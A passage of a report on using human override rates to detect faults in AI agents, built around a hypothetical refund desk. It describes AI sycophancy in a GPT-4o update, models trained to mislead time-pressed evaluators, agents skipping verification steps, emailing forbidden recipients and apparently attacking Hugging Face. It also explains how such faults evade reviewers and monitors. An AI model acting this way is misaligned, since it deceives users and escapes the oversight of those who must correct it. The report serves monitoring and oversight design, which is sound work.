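Neither study involved human reviewers, but a real pilot did. *Agentic AI systems don't fail suddenly — they drift over time* (2026), a contributor's column for the trade publication CIO.com, describes an agent that recommended lending decisions for a person to accept or override. At first, the agent consistently verified the applicant's income. After the team had, over time, adjusted the prompts, added a tool, upgraded the model and changed how the agent retried failed steps, it skipped income verification in roughly 20% to 30% of cases.

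Reviewers often still agreed with the agent's recommendations, and no single case looked clearly wrong. The columnist noticed this agent drift only by comparing many runs on similar applications with earlier ones. Of these examples, this case is the closest match to the refund desk, but it is an anecdote without case numbers or override rates, so overrides may have increased without anyone counting them.

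### Faults that people like

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests before the release had pointed in different directions:

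- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.
- No test before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems.

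OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update was the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

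User approval had made the update look good, but it had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An override rate has the same weakness if a team trains its agent to avoid overrides.

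OpenAI gives no figures for the user test, and its explanation of the cause is an early assessment. The quick reversal shows that feedback was of some use. A problem that a small test had missed became clear within days of the full release, though OpenAI doesn't say how much users' ratings helped reveal it.

#### High ratings for disempowering advice

Ratings of Claude show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used a classifier to identify conversations that could leave people with less control over their own beliefs, values or actions. In these conversations, Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory, call a user's partner toxic, or write all of a user's messages in a difficult relationship.

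Users rated these conversations above average, even when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements in ways they often regretted. Some had sent messages Claude wrote and later told it that the words didn't sound like them.

A low rating therefore depended on whether the user had recognised the harm, and users often recognise it later, outside the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* warns that its method can detect harm only if the user mentions it in the same conversation. The ratings also cover whole conversations, so users may have liked something other than the disempowering advice. People who choose to rate a conversation also aren't typical of all users.

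Approval doesn't always make such behaviour more common. The researchers also tested a preference model, which learns to predict good answers and is used to guide a language model's training. When it picked the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering advice, the amount of such advice didn't change much. This preference model had learned to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so its choices didn't simply reproduce users' ratings.

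At a refund desk, the equivalent might be an agent that adds a goodwill credit to every reply, which the retailer never wanted to pay for. Customers stop complaining and staff close their cases sooner, so nobody has a reason to reject the drafts, and the override rate could even fall.

### Faults that people can't see

Reviewers who want to find mistakes can still miss them, as the falling catch rates described earlier show. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an influential paper, suggests that training can make this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that score well with a reward model, usually one trained on people's ratings. The researchers used RLHF to train models on reading questions and programming problems, then gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

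Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, although correctness barely changed. They also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 41% to 65% in one of the reading tests. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

A later attempt to replicate the result failed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, reports serious problems in the original code. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. One trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

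Fluri and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the misleading pattern didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but it probably doesn't explain all of the original result.

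The original team defends its design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the same critique. The team argues that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that a reward model that isn't given the story resembles a person with no time to read it.

Fluri and colleagues dispute why the models became misleading. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody has refuted the finding that people given three minutes accepted many well-argued wrong answers. They also agree that training on approval can reward models for misleading people, and say this has already happened in real products trained on user feedback. But the 2024 study is no longer good evidence that ordinary training has this effect, or of how large the effect would be.

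Like the reward model that couldn't see the story, a reviewer who sees a refund proposal but not the order history lacks information she needs to judge it. If an update makes the agent's explanations more persuasive but no more accurate, she will override the agent less often.

### Actions that nobody reviews

Suppose the retailer gives its agent a new tool for sending vouchers and forgets to add vouchers to the review queue.

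| Action | Per week | Reviewed | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund drafts | 500 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Vouchers | 300 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Searches of customer records | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | None |

The override rate for the retailer's vouchers is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. If the dashboard shows "0 overrides" instead, vouchers look like the agent's best work. Searches are easy to overlook because few organisations ask anyone to approve them. In Voroshilov's study, the searches were the earliest sign of trouble, and they went too far even in the runs that led to no forbidden email.

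Where nobody reviews an agent's actions as they happen, a log of overrides contains nothing about them, however harmful they are. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a serious case. On 20 July 2026, the company found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

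### What is an absence of clusters worth?

How reassuring a quiet record should be depends on how often reviewers would have overridden the fault in question. Take the earlier damaged-parcel chart, with 500 reviewed actions a week, a 5% baseline and an alarm at 40 overrides. After an update, the retailer believes there is a 20% chance of a new fault that affects 50 of the 500 actions. The odds of a fault are then 0.25 to 1, and a quiet week changes them as follows:

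new odds = old odds × P(quiet week if there is a fault) / P(quiet week if there is none)

| Share of the affected actions that reviewers override | Chance of an alarm in a week | Chance of a fault after one quiet week | After four quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 0.3% | Almost zero |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| 5%, as for other actions | 0.3% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, one quiet week practically rules out the fault, whereas in the last row the retailer would learn nothing even from a quiet year. The last row covers a fault in the agent's hidden steps, a fault that reviewers can't recognise, and a fault in vouchers, which aren't in the refund queue. If reviewers like the fault and never override the affected actions, the expected count falls from 25 to between 22 and 23, which is too small a change to notice.

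The retailer can estimate which row applies by planting errors, but only for the kinds of fault it thinks to plant. OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o release, and a review team is similarly unlikely to plant a fault it doesn't expect. A lack of overrides is therefore very weak evidence that the agent is free of unfamiliar faults.

Other records can cover part of each gap.

| Why nobody overrides | Evidence that could reveal the fault | What it can still miss |
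|---|---|---|
| The fault is in the steps | A log of searches, tool calls and recipients, compared with what the agent may do | Breaches of rules that nobody wrote down |
| Reviewers like the result | Outcomes weeks later, and tests for the specific behaviour | Harm that people never recognise |
| Reviewers can't see the fault | Audits by independent experts with more time and the original documents | Errors that the experts can't recognise either |
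| Nobody reviews the action | A count of all actions next to the number reviewed, and audits of unreviewed ones | Actions outside the systems that keep logs |

#### Action logs

A log is useful only if someone has written down what the agent may do. In the asset-management study, simply comparing the 14 permitted recipients with the actual ones would have exposed every forbidden email. Without that list, a reviewer would have seen only 220 correct messages in the same log. Voroshilov notes that the firm would normally have kept the emails but not the searches, so it couldn't have shown a regulator how the agent chose its recipients.

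Comparing an agent's actions with a list of forbidden ones can also miss violations. Cao and colleagues counted only violations they had listed in advance, and they warn that capable models may find others. The lending pilot suggests also tracking how often the agent performs each normal step. A fall in income checks from nearly 100% to 75% would stand out even if no rule required the checks.

#### Outcome checks and independent audits

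Outcome checks work best when the outcome doesn't depend on what the reviewer or user thought at the time. For example, the refund desk can check whether goodwill credits have risen. For personal advice, a company might ask users weeks later whether they still agree with what they did. That would find some regret that never appears in the conversation, but people who still believe a false story would keep answering favourably. OpenAI's search for worsening moods has a similar limitation.

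Independent audits help most when the auditors can delay a release. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that something was wrong, but the company gave more weight to a favourable user test. It has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user data looks good.

Auditors should also check that overrides are counted correctly. During Voroshilov's study, a summary table left out one of the rules under test, so a breach that had occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as a row of zeros. A retailer can guard against this by passing a few known overrides through its system and confirming that they appear in the right slice. When a month shows no cluster of overrides, the retailer should also report how much reviewing was done, for example "no cluster in 2,000 reviewed refund drafts, 60% of seeded errors caught,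 no vouchers reviewed".

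## What should be done once a cluster is found?

Suppose the retailer's damaged-parcel chart raises an alarm. Staff have overridden 45 of the 500 drafts they reviewed this week, compared with the usual 25. The agent handles 2,000 such cases a week, and the other 1,500 refunds go out without review. If the 500 are a random sample, and staff override 60% of wrong drafts and 2% of acceptable ones, about 180 of the unreviewed refunds are wrong, roughly 100 more than usual. The retailer has to find the cause and decide what the agent may do in the meantime.

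### Saving the records and reading the cases

The retailer should copy the records before anyone tries a fix, because a fix can destroy the evidence. The records should include the agent's original drafts as well as the edited ones, the photos and order data the agent received, and the exact model, prompt, tools and settings.

Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend logging every run of an agent, including its written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and its output, in a file that nobody can alter unnoticed. They list only a hash of the input, which is a short code computed from the data. A hash can show whether two inputs are identical, but nobody can rebuild a photo from it, so the retailer has to keep the photo too. Hashes work better for prompts, because if the hash of the prompt in use differs from the hash of the approved one, somebody has changed the prompt.

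An analyst then reads all 45 overridden drafts and a random sample of 45 accepted ones. Suppose 30 of the overridden drafts concern parcels with several photos. If only 9 of the accepted drafts do, this is a good lead, since staff overrode about 25% of the drafts with several photos and 4% of the rest. If 28 of the accepted drafts do, the difference is too small to mean much.

#### Netflix's weekly sample

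Netflix also has people read accepted cases. An automated judge there decides which short texts about recommended titles are good enough to show, and Kong and colleagues check it using the weekly sample described earlier. The sample contains about 300 texts, including some that the judge passed immediately, some that it passed after a revision and some that it rejected. They keep the proportions the same each week so that the results are comparable, and they give newer titles extra weight because the judge is most likely to make mistakes on them.

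Besides the poor comparisons between stand-up specials, the raters found two kinds of problem that the agreement scores missed. Some texts were acceptable or not depending on how confidently they were phrased. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. Agreement scores are a poor way to find these, because the raters and the judge can agree perfectly while applying the same incomplete criteria. When a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

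The alarm limit is set two standard deviations below the average rater, which is a weakness because the limit drops when raters disagree. If three raters catch 95%, 93% and 91% of the bad texts, the judge has to catch about 89% to avoid an alarm. If they catch 95%, 85% and 75%, it has to catch only about 65%. Kong and colleagues chose this rule so that a week of difficult texts wouldn't count against the judge, but vague guidelines can also make raters disagree, which would lower the limit too.

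When an alarm goes off at Netflix, the judge is revised, and a person must approve the new version. Netflix keeps the old version in case it has to switch back. It has not yet needed to revise the judge this way in live use.

### Running the cheapest test first

The retailer can now list rival explanations and the quickest way to check each one. The replay time comes from the earlier example, and the other times are invented.

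| Possible explanation | Quickest test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter reviewers were on duty | Split the overrides by reviewer | 10 minutes |
| More of the orders were foreign | Recalculate the expected count for this week's orders | 10 minutes |
| The agent isn't receiving all the photos | Compare the order system with the agent's logs | 30 minutes |
| The new version is worse at judging photos | Replay old cases on both versions | 40 hours |

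Even if the retailer mainly suspects the new version, it should check the logs first. If there is a one-in-five chance that photos are missing, half an hour of checking saves an average of eight hours of replay.

Another reason to look outside the model is that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) found this in a review of 164 scholarly works, 100 practitioner records and other sources. Because one early error can cause several visible defects, Jarmak recommends changing the suspected cause and checking whether the later errors disappear.

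Suppose the logs show that since Monday's software update, the agent has received only the first photo of each parcel. As in the earlier replay, the analyst reruns the overridden drafts with and without the missing photos and finds that their absence explains most of the errors.

### Acting before the cause is known

Some faults are too serious to leave running while the retailer looks for the cause. Suppose a reviewer stops the agent from sending a customer's bank details to a stranger. No control chart would flag this single override, though one could easily flag a hundred edits that soften a greeting. The bank details matter far more, and other such messages may already have gone out. If staff review a quarter of the agent's messages and catch 60% of the faults like this in them, they catch 15% overall, so between five and six get through on average for every one caught. One case is too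 few to estimate a rate from, but it's enough reason to switch off the agent's access to bank details and search the logs the same day.

#### Review first, then quarantine

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a two-stage rule for their monitor of agents' written reasoning, based on a limit that unchanged agents should rarely exceed.

1. If the drift is between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, the agent keeps running while a person reads a random sample of its recent reasoning.
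2. If the drift is more than 1.5 times the limit, or if the first warning lasts too long, the system quarantines the agent. It also blocks every agent that depends on its output, and the quarantined agent must pass a full validation before it returns.

A warning may last two days for the riskiest agents, five for the middle group and 14 for the least risky. The process has two stages because a false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a review, but a lot if it shuts down a working agent.

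The rule could be adapted to overrides. For damaged parcels, the alarm is set at 40 overrides a week, 15 above the baseline of 25. The retailer might quarantine the agent at 48, about one and a half times as far above the baseline. This week's 45 would lead to a review. But a weekly chart is too slow for a two-day deadline, so the retailer would have to count overrides daily for its riskiest agents.

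The only test of the rule was a simulation with artificial data. The ten unchanged agents stayed below the limit, and the seven with added drift reached 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit. No agent fell between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, so the review stage was never used. The simulation therefore can't show whether reviewing first avoids needless shutdowns or delays necessary ones.

Severity affects the rule only through the agent's risk tier. The tier depends on the harm the agent could do, its independence and its tools, and an irreversible tool such as a wire transfer counts ten times as much as one that only reads internal data. The message with the bank details would not trigger either stage unless it also changed the agent's average reasoning. The retailer therefore needs a plan that takes both severity and statistical strength into account:

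| What staff override | A single case | A possible cluster | A cluster that recurs in new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone or wording | Correct the draft | Read the comments when convenient | Revise the style instructions |
| A wrong sum that the retailer can recover | Correct the draft | Review more cases and look for the cause | Restrict the agent or roll it back |
| An irreversible or forbidden action | Block that action and search the logs | Stop the agent | Keep it stopped until independent tests pass |

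### Choosing a response

For the damaged parcels, the retailer can compare how each response would affect the 1,500 unreviewed refunds, about 360 of which involve several photos. The table assumes that a review takes three minutes, and that staff handling a case without the agent take six minutes and make no mistakes.

| Response | Staff time per week | Wrong refunds prevented, out of about 180 |
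|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,500 drafts | 75 hours | 110 |
| Review only drafts with several photos | 18 hours | 85 |
| Let staff handle all cases with several photos | 36 hours | 140 |
| Roll back Monday's update | A few hours, once | 100 if the update is the cause |
| Stop using the agent for damaged parcels | 150 hours | 180 |

Knowing the cause makes extra review much more efficient. Reviewing every draft takes 41 minutes of work for each wrong refund prevented, while reviewing only the drafts with several photos takes about 13. The retailer should roll back the update, because that takes little effort and removes the cause. It should also recheck the 360 refunds already issued and test the same slice again next week.

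Rolling back the update doesn't help if the fault lies outside it, such as in a supplier's data feed. The retailer also loses every other improvement in the update. If the retailer can't roll back quickly, it can narrow the agent's permissions, for instance by sending all cases with several photos to staff or capping refunds at a small sum.

A cap has to be built into the payment system because, as Jarmak points out, a warning in the prompt removes none of an agent's capabilities. Advisory review has the same weakness, since the agent can still act after a reviewer records a rejection. The retailer should confirm with a harmless test case that a rejection blocks the payment. Jarmak recommends restoring permissions for one type of action at a time. Good results on refunds for late deliveries wouldn't justify automatic refunds for damaged parcels.

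Shutdown is the right choice if the agent may do serious harm and the retailer can't isolate the affected actions. It still needs preparation, because if the agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, an employee may pay the customer again.

### Training the agent on its overrides

Once the emergency is over, the retailer may want to train the agent on the corrections, but only some overrides are evidence of what the agent should recommend. Singh and colleagues match each of their five types of override to a different remedy, shown here with refund examples.

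| Type of override | What should change | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The information the system receives | Pass on notes from customers' phone calls |
| Judgment | What the system recommends | Use the correction as a training example |
| Workflow | Nothing in the recommendations | Repair the payment system |
| Protocol | The rules the system knows | Add the new cap on credits |
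| Capability | The estimate of staff skills, and support for staff | Teach staff to process cross-border refunds |

#### How a sound recommendation disappears

Singh and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what can happen if a system ignores these differences. The system correctly advises 50 primary care doctors to start a heart-failure drug for suitable patients. Fifteen accept, but 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist because they don't feel able to start the drug themselves. If the system learns by simply counting responses, it will rank referral higher and stop recommending the drug, which is the suppression bias mentioned earlier.

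The proposed remedy is to give more weight to people with more skill in the relevant field. If *κ* is a person's estimated skill from 0 to 1, the weight is:

weight = *β*₀ + *β*₁·*κ*

Suppose the 35 doctors who reject the recommendation have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept it have 0.9, and treat their decisions as weighted votes, which simplifies the actual model. With *β*₀ = 0.1 and *β*₁ = 0.9, the rejections have a total weight of 9.8 and the acceptances about 13.7, so the system keeps the recommendation. With both values at 0.5, the rejections outweigh the acceptances by 21 to about 14. The correction therefore works only if unskilled decisions count for very little.

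Estimating skill is also circular. The system rates doctors by how well its current idea of good treatment predicts their decisions, then uses the most skilled doctors to improve that idea. It could treat anyone who disagrees with it as incompetent. If the experienced doctors share a bad habit, the weighting strengthens that habit. Singh and colleagues want to test the result against patients' outcomes, and to reject a system whose preferred treatments are associated with worse outcomes. They acknowledge that this requires careful causal analysis, since a patient who is hospitalized after a referral might have been hospitalized without it.

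Suppression is hard to notice because nobody can override a recommendation that the system no longer makes. The override rate falls, just as it would if the system had improved. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally presenting recommendations the system has dropped, checking them against medical guidelines and keeping track of what it has stopped recommending. The refund desk could likewise check whether its agent still proposes cross-border refunds as often as the policy requires. It should also keep some corrections out of training to test whether the new version handles unseen cases correctly.

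### Why a low override rate is a bad target

Suppose a manager tells staff to keep the override rate for damaged parcels at or below 5%. If 12% of drafts are wrong and staff override 2% of acceptable drafts, they can reach the target by catching 27% of the wrong drafts instead of 60%. This doesn't require cheating, since an unsure reviewer may just let a few more drafts through near the end of the month. Other reviewers may approve a draft and correct the refund later in another system, or escalate the case so that it doesn't count as their override.

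If the agent's error rate rises again, staff under pressure to meet the target can approve even more wrong drafts, and the override rate will stay near 5%. Because of the target, the retailer can no longer rely on the override rate to detect the agent's errors.

An agent trained to avoid overrides could receive fewer of them without becoming more accurate, for example by making overly cautious proposals that nobody objects to.

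Jarmak recommends watching the relationship between a proxy measure and independent evidence of quality, because the proxy can keep improving after real quality has peaked. The retailer should therefore compare the override rate with the error rate that experts find in a random sample of all drafts. If both fall, the agent has probably improved. If only the override rate falls, the retailer should suspect its reviewers or its training method. Managers should apply any target to the error rate that experts find, and shouldn't reward or punish staff for how many overrides they make.

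### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. Providers develop these systems or market them under their own name, and deployers use them. High-risk uses include some in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that handles refunds probably isn't. The duties below come from the text of the Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 12* and the European Commission's *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 72*.

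| Article | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system must be able to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14, human oversight | Providers must enable overseers to spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse outputs, and stop the system safely |
| 26, deployers | Deployers must assign competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months |
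| 72, monitoring after sale | Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement structures.

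These dates apply to Articles 12, 14 and 26, but it is less clear whether they apply to Article 72. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering most high-risk duties in Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date stays the same for provisions without their own date. Article 72 therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because it requires providers to check compliance with rules that don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

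None of the four articles explicitly requires anyone to count or analyse overrides. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system. A provider could treat overrides as performance data under Article 72, although that article doesn't mention them. AAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a non-binding guide, suggests logging users' changes to outputs.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading of Article 12, under which logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't enough where people and AI work together, because they don't show how people exercised oversight. It proposes also recording points of human review, attempts to repair mistakes and who made the final decision. This is a legal interpretation, illustrated with an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline's chatbot.

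A cluster can still create a legal duty once a deployer knows about it. Article 26 requires an employer to suspend use of its applicant-ranking agent, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, if it has reason to think the agent may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. If reviewers keep reversing the agent's rejections of older applicants, the employer could have such a reason.
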